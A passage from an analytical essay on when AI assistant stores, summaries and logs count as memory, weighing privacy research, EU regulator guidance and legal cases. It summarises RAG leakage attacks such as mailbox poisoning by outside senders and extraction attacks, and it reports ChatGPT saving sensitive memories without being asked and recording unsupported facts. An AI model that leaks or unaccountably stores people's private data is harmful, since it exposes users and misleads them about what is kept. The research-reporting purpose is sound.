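Email is less clear-cut. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) describes an assistant that embeds a person's whole mailbox, including subject lines, message bodies and attachments, and can draft and send messages. If Ana dictates an email to her pharmacist on Monday, it will normally be saved in her sent folder. Once the software indexes that folder, a search on Friday can find the email. The product may have no feature called memory, yet Monday's conversation has gone through W into *S* and out again through R. Anyone who knows Ana's address can also add to this store by sending her text that the assistant may later retrieve.

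The insurer's case files raise a different problem because the person in the records is not the person using the assistant. The insurer could truthfully say that its assistant keeps nothing from its conversations with staff, but the assistant could still tell a claims handler about Ana's seizure, even though she has never used it. A law on companion chatbots would have no reason to cover this product, but data protection law fully applies to the file.

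Whether the assistant searches without being asked affects what people can expect. If Ana types "find the email from the neurology clinic", the assistant works like a search box, and she knows where the answer came from. If she asks about van jobs and the answer draws on her clinic appointments, she may not know that it searched her mailbox. Searching the licensing manual unasked is harmless, so unasked searching alone isn't enough to count as memory. It matters when the collection holds personal information, and more so when that information came from earlier conversations.

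Past chats can have all three features and are the least controversial thing to call memory. *Anbindung eines RAG-Subsystems an ein KI-System mit Sprachmodell*, by Bavaria's data protection commissioner (Der Bayerische Landesbeauftragte für den Datenschutz), lists prompts and chat history among the things a language model uses even without RAG, and document collections and databases among the sources that RAG adds. Chat history falls into both groups once an assistant can search old conversations, because it is then also a document collection.

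### A technique or a whole system

AEPD, the Spanish regulator, lists RAG among the techniques for implementing an agent's memory, alongside ordinary files, databases and summaries. Loomba and Leong, the ZwillGen lawyers, partly agree that memory is just a "glorified RAG system." They write that both retrieve text and supply it to the model, but memory draws on past conversations and preferences, while RAG usually draws on reference documents. A useful memory system must also identify what to save, work out how it relates to existing records, and deal with outdated or contradictory information.

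These positions are compatible. AEPD describes a way to build the read step, and Loomba and Leong point out that memory also needs a write step. Legislators should be careful with the lawyers' list, though, because it describes a good memory system. Software that saves every chat word for word, never updates anything and searches all of them would fail every item on the list, but it could still bring up Ana's epilepsy on Friday. If a legal definition required the system to choose what to save, a company could avoid the definition by saving everything.

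### Otto's notebook

Philosophers have argued since the 1990s about when an outside record counts as memory. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) imagine two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address in it and goes there too.

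Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto did as well, because the notebook does for him what biological memory does for her. One could say instead that Otto only believes that the address is in his notebook. They reply that this adds a pointless step to every explanation of what he does, much as if we explained Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory. They then list the features of the case that make it convincing:

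- Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
- The information is directly available without difficulty.
- He automatically accepts what he finds there.
- He consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether the last feature is necessary. They consider a guidebook that Otto consults once a much weaker case. They expect the internet to fail on several counts for most people, but think certain files on a person's own computer might qualify.

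By this standard Ana's past chats are probably not part of her memory, since she makes most decisions without looking at them. They look more like part of the assistant's memory. *Memory in the Loop* (Khan and Lipizzi, 2026) applies the notebook test to AI agents and treats constancy and easy access largely as a matter of speed. A store inside the agent's own program responded in roughly a ten-thousandth of a second, fast enough to consult at every step of a task, while a store reached over a network takes about a tenth of a second. When the time agents could spend on memory was fixed, those with the fast store repeated none of 12 actions, while those with the slow one repeated 7.2 on average.

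Speed was not sufficient. In another of their experiments, four models worked on a task with a context window too small to hold the whole conversation. Without a store, the agents recalled none of five facts at the end. With one, they recalled between 3.6 and 4.8 on average, depending on the model. The store contained every fact they missed. The agents had saved up to 17 items but read the store only once per run, taking the top eight, and duplicates had crowded out other facts. Checking for duplicates before each save raised the scores to between 4.8 and 5. The result supports Loomba and Leong's point that a useful memory needs some judgement about what to save. It also shows that a system can have a record constantly available and hardly use it. Mainen's *The Library Theorem* (2026) requires actual use, so indexed files are not part of an extended system if the model ignores them because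 it "already knows" the answer.

Otto's test has a serious gap for legal purposes. An assistant that searches the licensing manual before every answer and accepts whatever it finds meets the first three conditions as well as Otto does. The manual would then count as the assistant's memory, although it contains nothing from any conversation. Those three conditions measure how much a system relies on a record, and only the doubtful fourth concerns where the record came from. A rule meant to cover what assistants carry over from Ana's conversations therefore needs a separate condition about how the record was written. The test's emphasis on speed doesn't help a regulator either, because a slow search reveals her epilepsy just as a fast one does.

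The main objection to Clark and Chalmers is that they confuse being connected to something with being part of it. Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, call this the coupling-constitution fallacy. Nerve cells connect to muscles and make them contract, but they are not part of the muscles. In the same way, Otto can carry his notebook everywhere and trust it completely without it becoming part of his memory. Adams and Aizawa want a theory of what makes a process cognitive. They propose, in part, that thoughts have meaning in their own right, whereas words on paper have meaning only by social convention. They add that brains process information differently from notebooks and electronic devices.

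Clark rejected these arguments in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2006), and Piredda also defended the extended mind in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* (2017). The dispute continues, but lawmakers don't have to wait for it to be settled. Clark and Chalmers describe a twin of Otto who mistakenly wrote "51st Street" in his notebook and so walks to the wrong place. Adams and Aizawa can deny that the notebook is part of the twin's mind and still agree that the entry sent him there. That is enough for a functional definition, which identifies memory by its effect on later behaviour.

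### What leaks out

The choice of collection also determines what a RAG system can reveal. *PrivacyBench* (Mukhopadhyay, Reddy et al., 2025) tested assistants that search a person's messages, purchases and chats. It simulated a community whose members had secrets, each with a list of people allowed to know it. A language model played an acquaintance and tried to draw the secrets out over several turns. Across five models, the assistants revealed a secret in 15.8% of conversations, or 5.12% when instructed to protect privacy. These figures count only complete disclosures, not hints.

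In one example, private information leaks without anyone prying. A user tells a colleague in confidence that he plans to resign, and later asks the assistant to write to his manager about "future goals". The search finds the resignation chat because it is closely related in meaning, and the draft announces his new job. The similarity score doesn't reflect who may receive a passage. The privacy instruction applied to the model but didn't change the search, so private passages could still reach the model's input.

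Deliberate attacks can do much worse. In *LeakDojo*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran six published attacks on RAG systems, using fourteen language models and four collections, one of which held corporate email from Enron. Results varied widely by model. One attack on the email collection extracted 88% of the theoretical maximum when Gemini 3 Flash wrote the answers and 7% when DeepSeek-V3 did. Models that followed instructions better tended to leak more, and changes that kept answers closer to the retrieved text could also increase leakage. This is a problem for designers, who otherwise want an assistant that sticks to its sources. Such an assistant also comes closest to Otto's automatic trust in his notebook.

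A RAG system can reveal information that isn't in its collection. In *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026) used three older models whose training data included Enron emails, and had them search Wikipedia articles that contained none of the contact details being tested. They counted a detail as leaked from training only if it was absent from the model's input at that moment, which excluded 29% to 53% of the apparent leaks. With the search on, the models disclosed 3.6 to 4.9 times as many contact details when the application resent the full conversation as when it cleared the history before each message. Anyone investigating how Ana's phone number got into an answer therefore needs the exact input, since the number could have come from the collection, the conversation or the model's training.

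Embeddings can also reveal the text they were made from. Some organisations store only the embeddings and discard the text, assuming that nobody can turn the numbers back into words. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained models to recover text from embeddings produced by three embedding models. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, they recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts and 24.5% of general ones exactly, apart from capital letters and surrounding spaces. The prompts were 60 to 80 characters long, and Ana's question about epilepsy medicine and the hay fever tablet has 68.

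Her odds may differ from 47.4%. The health prompts often followed stock patterns such as "What are the symptoms of", which may have made them easier to reconstruct, and Elaasar and Lopes caution against applying the figure to clinical notes. They also trained each model only once. But an attacker doesn't need every word, and a reconstruction that got the tablet wrong could still contain "epilepsy". A company that deletes Ana's message but keeps its embedding may still be storing what she said.

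### What the German authorities require

DSK's guidance covers organisations that use RAG with embeddings and a vector database, which stores the embeddings for searching. It mainly assumes that one organisation runs the whole system. The duties it describes apply to the personal data in the collection, whether or not anyone calls the collection memory.

The guidance relies on the fact that a company can correct or delete stored text far more easily than what a model learned in training. DSK says that people's rights of access, correction and deletion cover the prompt, the output, the original documents and the vector database, wherever these contain personal data. It considers the problem of applying these rights to language models themselves largely unsolved.

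To delete Ana's file, the insurer has to remove both the original document and the database entries made from it. The next round of indexing will restore the entries if the original remains, and the assistant can keep quoting a deleted document until its entries are removed too.

DSK also expects organisations to control who can search what. A language model cannot limit what it has learned to certain users, but a database can limit who sees its records. The insurer can therefore let a claims handler search Ana's file and block the marketing department from doing so. Staff must have the right role for their task before the search runs. Under these conditions, DSK accepts that a RAG system may process health data, provided the organisation doesn't also train the model on that data.

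The organisation also needs a legal basis before it embeds Ana's file, because embedding the file and storing the result is already processing of personal data, even if nobody ever asks about her. DSK wants organisations to check whether embedding still serves the purpose for which they collected the data, because embedding prepares the text for a language model and makes it searchable by meaning. Using RAG doesn't make earlier violations lawful, such as a developer's unlawful training of the model.

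The accuracy of answers depends partly on the document collection, which the organisation has to keep complete and up to date. But when the documents contradict what the model learned in training, the model may answer from its training instead. So even after the insurer corrects a mistake in Ana's file, an answer about her could in principle still be wrong. DSK suggests instructing the system to answer only from the documents, which reduces the problem but doesn't rule it out.

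DSK's remaining worry is that a language model may combine documents from the collection with personal data it already contains. An organisation usually doesn't know what those data are. For example, the model may combine Ana's file with something it learned about her elsewhere, such as from a local news report about an accident. This could breach the rule that an organisation may use data only for the purpose for which it collected them, and the answer might not show that the model had combined the two. DSK tells organisations to look for effective safeguards when they design the system, but it doesn't name any that would reliably prevent this.

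## Are stored summaries and user profiles memory?

When an assistant searches Ana's past chats, it finds her own words, whereas a summary or profile is text the software wrote about her. If the software can later insert that text into the model's input, the text can take the full path from W through *S* to R, so it is memory under a functional definition. Whether the text is accurate and whether Ana can see all of it are less clear, and both affect how a rule should treat it.

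### From a chat to a profile

Earlier sections treated W as a single step, but for summaries it has at least two parts. Extraction, E, turns the latest exchange into short notes. Updating, U, fits those notes into the existing store:

W(*S*, *x*, *y*) = U(*S*, E(*x*, *y*))

Suppose Ana writes on Tuesday, "My friend Ben is coming to dinner. He's deathly allergic to peanuts, and he only eats meat when his sister isn't there. What can I cook?" A careless system might handle it like this:

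| Stage | Text in the store | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | "Allergic to peanuts. Doesn't eat meat." | Lost Ben, the severity and the condition about his sister |
| Updating | "Ana is a vegetarian with a peanut allergy." | Gave Ben's diet to Ana |
| Profile | "Ana watches what she eats for health reasons." | Invented a motive |

Information is lost at extraction, because E could return the same note if Ana had the allergy herself. U and R cannot distinguish the two cases afterwards. The system could recover the difference only from the original chat, if it still has it.

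In *MemFail*, Garg, Song and colleagues (2026) tested four open-source memory systems for this kind of loss. One of their examples is "deathly allergic to peanuts" being shortened to "allergic to peanuts". They also wrote short essays about invented characters, each containing a rule with a condition. In one, a man called Thorne starts building clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The stored notes mentioned the automatons and his motivation but left out the number, so the assistant could not give a firm no when asked about a day when his motivation was 5. When the researchers spread such a rule over three sentences, all four systems dropped or altered important details. Using a stronger model to write the notes mostly didn't help.

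Rolling summaries add a further risk of losing details because the software keeps rewriting them. It produces each day's summary from the previous day's summary and that day's conversation. Suppose each rewrite has a 98% chance of keeping a particular detail, independently of the others. The chance that the detail is still there after 30 daily rewrites is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. A system can avoid this compounding loss by returning to the original chats each time, which takes more computation.

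Keeping every chat word for word removes summary errors, but Garg and colleagues found that it made retrieval worse. If someone mentions a fedora, a beanie and a bucket hat in three separate chats and then asks which hats to pack, the search has to find all three chats. Word-for-word storage also keeps everything the person typed, so a regulator's aim of accurate records conflicts here with its aim of having companies hold little data.

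### Errors that feed on themselves

A vague note can lead the model to invent the missing details. *MemGuard* (2026) gives the example of a system whose only relevant note is that the user mentioned managing a chronic condition. When asked which medication the user takes, the model answers metformin, a diabetes drug, taken daily. If W then saves that answer, the invented drug is stored too.

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *HaluMem*, tested how often memory systems save an assistant's false remarks. They generated long conversations between an assistant and 20 invented users, in which the assistant made false remarks that the users never confirmed. The systems that captured the most of what they should have kept also saved the most false remarks. MemOS saved about 55% of the false remarks in the shorter version of the test and 71% in the longer one. Memobase saved only 19% in the shorter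 version, but it also captured just 15% of the facts it should have kept.

No system scored above 62% for the accuracy of everything it extracted, and most missed more than half of the updates they should have made, such as a user's health going from good to poor. Several of the researchers work at MemTensor, which makes MemOS, the system that did best overall. The conversations were synthetic and included traps, and the products have had a year to improve, so I would take the pattern of errors more seriously than the percentages.

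Updating stored facts can leave outdated ones in place or delete true ones. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (Deng and Sinchaisri, 2026) describes a system that files each fact under a slot, such as "Alex, time of the daily meeting", and replaces the old value when a new one arrives in the same slot. When the system ignored the slots, 70.3% of its 1,200 test prompts contained an outdated value, usually next to the current one. With correct slots, none did. But putting a fact in the wrong slot can delete a true one. When the researchers misfiled 5% of updates in this way, the current value was missing for 6.1% of queries.

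Even with correct slots, 145 of the 223 queries in which a first name could mean more than one person brought in a fact about the wrong one. If Ana has two friends called Ben, the system could easily attribute one's peanut allergy to the other. Deng and Sinchaisri's test deliberately revised 80% of its facts, far more than most people would revise theirs, so the 70.3% is higher than it would be in ordinary use. Their method is still useful because it checks the text given to the model before the model answers. A model that receives both the old and the new meeting time may pick the right one by luck, and a test of answers alone would miss the error.

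### What ChatGPT saved about 65 people

Simulated users can show how memory fails, but not what a company's product records about real people. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. The participants used their right of access under the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, to get their ChatGPT data, then donated it to the researchers. The files mark each point where ChatGPT wrote to its saved memories, so the researchers could match each entry to the message that triggered it. They found 2,050 entries across 65 of the 80 participants.

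| Result | How the researchers measured it | Agreement with human annotators |
|---|---|---|
| 96% of entries not requested by the user | Keyword search | None described |
| 28% contain personal data, 7% special-category data | GPT-4o, given the GDPR's definitions | 74% on average, on 100 entries in English |
| 52% contain psychological information | GPT-4o, using seven categories | 93% on average |
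| 84% "grounded" in what the user said | Average word overlap with the user's whole history | Not applicable |
| 9% weakly supported or unsupported | GPT-4o as judge | 93.7% on average, on 50 entries |

To get the 96% figure, they searched the triggering messages for terms such as "remember", "note that", "store" and "forget", and found them in only 84 cases. The terms are English, and 30 of the 65 people mostly used other languages, so the search would miss a request from an Italian who typed "ricorda che". It would also count a question about which store sells running shoes as a request, because the question contains the word "store". I suspect the true share of requests is somewhat above 4%, but it would have to be about twelve times that figure for users to have asked for half of the entries.

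EU law gives its strictest protection to special-category data, which includes information about health, religion and ethnicity. OpenAI's policy at the time was to save sensitive information only if the user asked. About 140 of the 2,050 entries (7%) contained special-category data, but the researchers found only 84 requests of any kind. Even if every request had concerned sensitive data, about 60 entries would have violated the policy. About a third of participants had health information in their saved memories.

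The estimates that 28% of entries contained personal data and 7% contained special-category data are rough because they depend on GPT-4o's labels, which human annotators agreed with only 74% of the time on 100 checked entries. The annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. If the checked entries had the same mix as the full set, someone who answered "no" to every question would have agreed with GPT-4o 72% of the time on personal data and 93% of the time on special-category data, an average of 82.5%, which is higher than the annotators' rate.

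The 28% also has a problem that better labelling wouldn't fix. Like Ana's records, every entry is linked to somebody's account. "User likes Nirvana" names nobody, but OpenAI can tell whose entry it is. Nearly all 2,050 entries are therefore arguably personal data, and the participants obtained them through a right that covers only personal data. GPT-4o labelled the text of the entries, so the 28% is probably closer to the share that would look personal to a stranger who didn't know whose they were. A company would be misreading the figure if it cited it to argue that data protection law doesn't cover the other 72%.

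The 52% is less alarming than it sounds because the most common of the seven categories, desires, includes ordinary preferences and goals. Desires appeared in 73% of the entries with psychological content. Emotions appeared in 14% of them, or about 7% of all entries. One of these records that a user compared their hair to a basket of bananas, but some are intimate, such as one recording that a user felt lonely at times despite having friends and family.

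The 84% figure is the most likely to mislead. It is the average share of an entry's words that appear somewhere in the user's history, but Dash and colleagues present it as the share of memories directly grounded in what users said. Counting only the message that triggered the entry lowers the average to 47%. The history also includes earlier memories, which ChatGPT wrote. The false entry "User is allergic to peanuts" for Ana would score 100%, because "is", "allergic", "to" and "peanuts" all appear in her message about Ben and "user" appears in almost any earlier entry.

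The GPT-4o judge's ratings are better evidence. It rated 77% of entries as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, and 9%, about 185 entries or nearly three per person, as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of those 185 may be correct, because the judge could not see files that users had uploaded. Others went well beyond what the user had said. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana, which is a fair guess. Another asked for a more interesting occupation for someone, apparently a fictional character, and ChatGPT recorded the new job as a fact.

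Dash and colleagues also built a tool that rewrites a message before the user sends it, turning "I really need to quit smoking cannabis", for example, into a general question about strategies for quitting. They tested the rewriting on only about 36 messages, and the answers stayed similar to the original answers. The tool would have helped Ana with her question about the hay fever tablet. But using it means hiding personal circumstances from an assistant that appeals to people because it takes those circumstances into account.

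The participants were frequent users, mostly in Europe and the United States. The study covers only the list of saved memories, not the broader summary that ChatGPT now keeps.

### What the user can see

The old list was easier to check because each entry on the screen was the stored text. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a newer design, in which a background process draws on many conversations to maintain one combined record. The process can revise the record when nobody has typed anything, for example by changing "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. The Decoder reports that scores on OpenAI's own tests of whether memory stays current rose from 52.2% last year to 75.1%.

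Users see a summary of this combined record. If we write Z for the step that produces the summary page, Ana sees Z(*S*), while the model receives R(*S*, *x*), which may include details the page omits. OpenAI says the page may omit a detail because it is less relevant, unsuitable for the summary, or from a source that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. The "unsuitable" details could include the ones Ana would most want to check. The option to delete memory and turn it off removes the remembered information "shown in the summary", but it is unclear what happens to the rest.

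According to Search Engine Journal, users in 2025 could not view or change what ChatGPT took from their chat history. They could only switch the feature on or off. The programmer Simon Willison objected to what he called a dossier in *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier* (2025). The summary page improves on that, but it is worse for people who relied on the exact list of saved memories. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user asks for a way to pin exact memories so that the system cannot rewrite or merge them.

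Anthropic's current version of Claude lists everything it has saved as memory in short files, organized by topic, that users can edit. Past chats are not in that list, but users can open them too. Even on request, Claude does not save government ID numbers, criminal history or immigration status. Google's record is mixed. Users can find and edit the facts they told Gemini to save, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. For the business version, Google Cloud's *Configure personalization and memory* describes a profile section where people enter their name, role and industry, and says separately that the system infers their location and stylistic preferences. If the profile page showed only what people entered, it would leave out the inferred details, which they had no chance to check.

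Chen and colleagues could not score how accurately the memory system Zep extracted facts because it had no function for returning what it had saved from a given session. Outside testers can't measure how much of the stored text is wrong if they can't retrieve it.

### Is a profile just customer data?

A company could fairly reply that none of this is new. Hotels note that a guest wants a quiet room, and shops guess what their customers will buy next. Data protection law already applies to those records, so a separate category for memory might only add paperwork.

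The objection is mostly right about Ana's rights to see, correct and delete records. A hotel that infers facts about her raises much the same dispute over her rights to those facts. If a rule gave people stronger or weaker rights over "memory" than over a customer file, companies would also be tempted to move records to whichever category gave people weaker rights.

The objection is much weaker for rules about what a product may do. A hotel's "quiet room" field normally affects one decision, about rooms. Ana's profile is ordinary prose that the software can add to the model's input before almost any answer, so a sentence about her health could change a recipe, a cover letter or, if the company allows it, an advertisement. Dash and colleagues also note that advertising platforms mostly sort people into broad groups, while ChatGPT records their individual goals and intentions. That makes a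 profile more sensitive, but it is a poor basis for a legal distinction, since a hotel's notes about a regular guest can be intimate too.

A better test is how the software writes and reads the record, and by that test one customer database can hold both documents and memory. If staff type "quiet room" and the hotel's chatbot reads it, the chatbot is looking up a document. If the chatbot adds "seems to be going through a divorce" after a conversation and reads that on the guest's next visit, the database is working as its memory. The same text can also change from a document to memory. A summary that Ana copies out of another assistant is a document until she pastes it into Gemini's import page, where Google treats it as memory. Any mistakes in the summary are imported too, and the chats that would expose them may not be.

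Profiles that combine chats with other data are the hardest to classify. California's law on children's chatbots covers the use of prior conversations in future ones, so a profile built only from purchases would fall outside it, even if it changed the chatbot's answers in the same way. Many profiles will draw on both conversations and purchases. Once U has merged a remark about peanuts with a shopping history into "prefers nut-free products", no one can tell from that phrase what came from the chat. A company that wanted to apply the rule to only part of a profile would have to record the source of each statement when the software writes it, and keep that record through every later rewrite.

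## When does a log of past activity become memory?

Ana's question about epilepsy medicine was saved in her chat and also produced a log entry: "Mon 09:14, account 4471, one request, topic: health". Companies keep logs for security, debugging, audit and legal reasons, and some logs hold the full text of what people typed. Under a functional definition, a log becomes memory when software can use something from it in a later answer. A log that only an auditor reads is still personal data about Ana, but it cannot affect what the assistant tells her.

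Auditors can also change later answers by editing the assistant's instructions. Suppose an auditor reads a sample of logs, notices that the assistant often warns people with epilepsy against driving, and rewrites its general instructions. If Ana's Monday chat was in the sample, it has affected Friday's answers through the auditor. If that counted as memory, so would every bug fix prompted by a log. The new instructions contain nothing about Ana and apply to everyone, so a sensible definition would exclude them and depend on whether software retrieves information from a particular conversation.

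An auditor may also run a language model over the logs. Ana's entry then goes into that model's input, but the assistant she talks to still has no access to it. Information from the entry reaches the assistant only if the auditing software passes back a finding about her.

### Four ways back to the model

Write *L* for the log. In an audit-only system, *L* appears nowhere in the expression for Friday's answer. Four common arrangements put it there.

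| Route | What comes back | Where it goes | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search over past chats | Passages from old conversations | The model's input | When the user asks, or when the software rates them relevant |
| An agent's action history | Earlier steps, results and errors | The model's input | At the next step, or at the start of a similar task |
| Safety check across sessions | Often just a score or a flag | The model's input, or a rule outside the model | Before or during an answer |
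| Training on logged chats | Small changes to the parameters, no stored text | The model itself | When the developer releases a new version |

A search over past chats uses the log as its store, so the read step is *c* = R(*L*, *x*). When a company adds this feature, the transcripts do not change, but years of old records become memory that day. This happened to ChatGPT users in April 2025, when the assistant began to draw on all their past conversations.

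Within one run, an agent's software usually adds each action and its result to the input for the next step. After a crash, the agent can read a log file in a new run to find out where it stopped. An agent can also draw examples from its log, which the AEPD, Spain's data protection regulator, calls episodic memory. Suppose a city's parking permit agent has the log line "Case 381, A. Ruiz, certificate missing, phoned neurology clinic, arrived in 4 days". When another applicant's certificate is missing, the software inserts this line to show what worked last time, and the input for a stranger's case now includes Ruiz's name and clinic. Removing the name would help, although in a small town the rest of the line might still identify Ruiz.

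A safety check can use old sessions without putting any of their text in front of the model. A separate program G reads the log and the new message and returns a score, *g* = G(*L*, *x*). Depending on *g*, the application might show a helpline number, switch to a more cautious model or refuse to continue. A teenager's remark about suicide on Monday could therefore prompt help on Friday. An inspector who read only the model's input on Friday could find nothing from Monday and conclude that Monday's session had no effect, but comparing answers with and without the log would reveal the effect. A score keeps even less context than a summary does, so a value of 0.8 does not show whether the person was describing their own thoughts or writing a novel.

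Training is the only route that changes the model, from M to M′ = T(M, *L*), where T is the training run. One chat among a vast number usually leaves little trace, though models sometimes repeat text from their training data. The timing of a deletion matters more here than on the other routes. If Ana deletes her chat before the developer assembles the training data, it never reaches the parameters. If she deletes it afterwards, the search can no longer find it, but M′ does not change.

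### What six developers allowed themselves

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues examined how far companies' own policies allow them to train models on user data. They compared the policies in force in May 2025 at Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which by some estimates account for nearly 90% of the US chatbot market. The main privacy policies were often too general, so the researchers followed their links to further documents and opened new accounts to collect what users see at sign-up and in the settings. OpenAI relied on at least six separate policies. The researchers coded each company's documents mainly against the principles of California's consumer privacy law.

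All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default. Most required users to opt out if they objected, and some offered no way to do so. Some kept chats indefinitely. Four of the six appeared to include children's chats in training.

The word "appeared" is necessary because a privacy policy shows what a company permits itself to do, and the company may do less. King and colleagues also found that the policies often left out essential information. The study is good evidence that chat logs were potential training material by default in 2025, but weaker evidence of which logs were used to train any particular model. The companies may also have changed their settings in the eighteen months since.

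### The log as "shadow memory"

The AEPD calls activity logs "shadow memory" whether or not they are fed back to a model. It analyzes what people do with the logs, and the same file can lead to good or bad results.

If Ana learns that someone has been talking about her seizures, the city can use a log of every document the permit agent opened to check who had access to her certificate. If the agent wrongly refuses her permit, the log helps staff reconstruct how that happened. AEPD treats such uses as data protection by design, and adds that a log can deter abuse. But the log may also show what each caseworker asked, when, and how often. AEPD calls it hyper-surveillance when a log stores more about staff than privacy and security require. The people who manage the logs may also break confidentiality, an intruder may copy the logs, or the organisation may reuse them, for example to adjust a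 language model. Such reuse can conflict with purpose limitation, the EU rule that ties personal data to the purpose for which an organisation collected them.

AEPD also notes that a language model's log can bring together data kept in separate stores. Suppose the city keeps permits, housing and job applications in three separate stores, as AEPD recommends, but one model serves all three. If the software around the model logs every prompt and inference, someone with access to the log can find both Ana's permit records and her job application, even though a search of the permit store would not find the job application. The exposure may be greater when an outside company runs the model, because the combined log sits on that company's servers. AEPD's possible safeguards include a selective no-log policy, which would let the city turn off logging where it does more harm than good.

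### Logs that European law will require

The EU's AI Act will require logging for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used for certain listed purposes, such as screening job applicants, and AI that serves as a safety component of regulated products.

| Provision | Who must act | Duty | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Provider, the organisation that develops the system | Make automatic recording of events technically possible | The system's whole lifetime |
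| Article 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control | Six months |
| Article 26(6) | Deployer, the organisation that uses the system | Keep the logs under its control | Six months |

The lifetime in the first row is how long the system must be able to record, and Article 12 sets no period for keeping the records. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, the aim is traceability appropriate to the system's purpose. That does not necessarily mean keeping every prompt word for word. The period in Article 19 must also suit the system's purpose, so the six-month minimum can be too short. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19* shows that the minimum does not apply where other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The appliedAI Institute summarises the deployer's duty in similar terms. The GDPR sets no number of months, so a provider who believes that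 data protection requires a shorter period has no figure to rely on.

None of this applies until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, or until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The EU postponed both dates this year through Regulation 2026/1744, partly because the technical standards were late.

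When the rules apply, they will not normally cover Ana's chats with a general assistant, which does not become high-risk because someone mentions a medicine. They will cover the software that an employer uses to rank her application for the delivery job. The employer could keep the logs for six months and either store them in an archive that the software never reads or let the software search them for examples of good and bad applicants. Both arrangements would satisfy the six-month minimum, but only the second would give the software a memory of Ana.

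### Chats that users deleted and OpenAI kept

A log can still exist after deletion has removed every way for the model to use it. For example, The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and on 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in the federal court in Manhattan, ordered OpenAI to preserve and set apart all output logs "that would otherwise be deleted", even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. The publishers wanted evidence of ChatGPT reproducing their articles, and argued that people who used it to get round a paywall might be especially likely to delete their chats. OpenAI objected on grounds of user privacy, but the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in June.

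OpenAI usually erased deleted chats within 30 days. If Ana had deleted her epilepsy chat on 1 June 2025, it would have disappeared from her history, and she could reasonably have expected OpenAI to erase it by early July. Under the order, OpenAI had to keep a copy. The company said only a small legal and security team could access the preserved data. The chat could therefore no longer affect an answer, but a lawyer might one day read it. The court clarified that the order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, although OpenAI does store those business customers' chats for a period that each customer's administrators control. The order also did not cover developers whose contracts provided for no retention, because OpenAI had agreed not to store their data.

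On 9 October 2025 Wang approved an agreement that ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve chats as of 26 September. OpenAI went back to erasing newly deleted chats, but it had to keep the data it had already set apart and continue preserving data from accounts that the publishers identified. The dispute then moved to a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the sample in November, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

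Legislators who require a company to delete a chat should therefore specify whether the company must remove the chat from the user's view, block the model's access to it or erase every copy. During the summer of 2025, OpenAI could do only the first two for Ana.

### Character.AI's chats change hands

Stored chats can also pass to a new owner. On Character.AI, people talk to invented characters, many of them as friends or therapists, and return to the same ones for months. The company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and put all or substantially all of its assets up for sale, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

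Giella reports in Newsweek (*List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*) that the assets in the Character.AI sale include private chat histories. The states count more than 21 million US accounts in the sale, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The records also contain IP addresses and the risk scores that Character.AI gave to users it had flagged. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of user data. Duncan (2026), writing for Oregon's attorney general in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats*, warned that the buyer would have no duty to honour deletion requests. The first contract for the platform, worth $10 million, depended on a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without asking users again (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further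 consent*).

The auction ended with a higher price and a narrower transfer. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder, at more than $32 million, and denied that this was a sale to a data buyer. User information will move with the platform so that people can continue their chats, but the buyer will not receive accounts of users under 18 or data associated with them. The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December 2026, and the company expects to complete it around the end of the month.

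If it works, the exclusion of minors answers the states' most serious complaint. It depends on the company knowing a user's age, so it would miss a 14-year-old who signed up with a false birth date. It is also unclear whether the exclusion covers someone who shared her troubles at 16 and has since turned 18. In its announcement, the company did not mention deletion requests or any limit on what the buyer may do with adults' chats.

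The company's explanation for moving the chats is fair, since a companion that lost every past conversation would be worth little to the people attached to it. But the buyer will control all four routes for the same records, not just the characters' memory, and could start training on chats that a user had kept only to reread, unless the court or other law prevents it. The winning bid also covers the AI models. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, wants the sale paused until the court establishes how the company built those models and whether it had a right to the data. If the models were trained on children's chats, excluding the transcripts from the sale would not remove that data from the models.

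### Deleting for privacy, keeping for investigation

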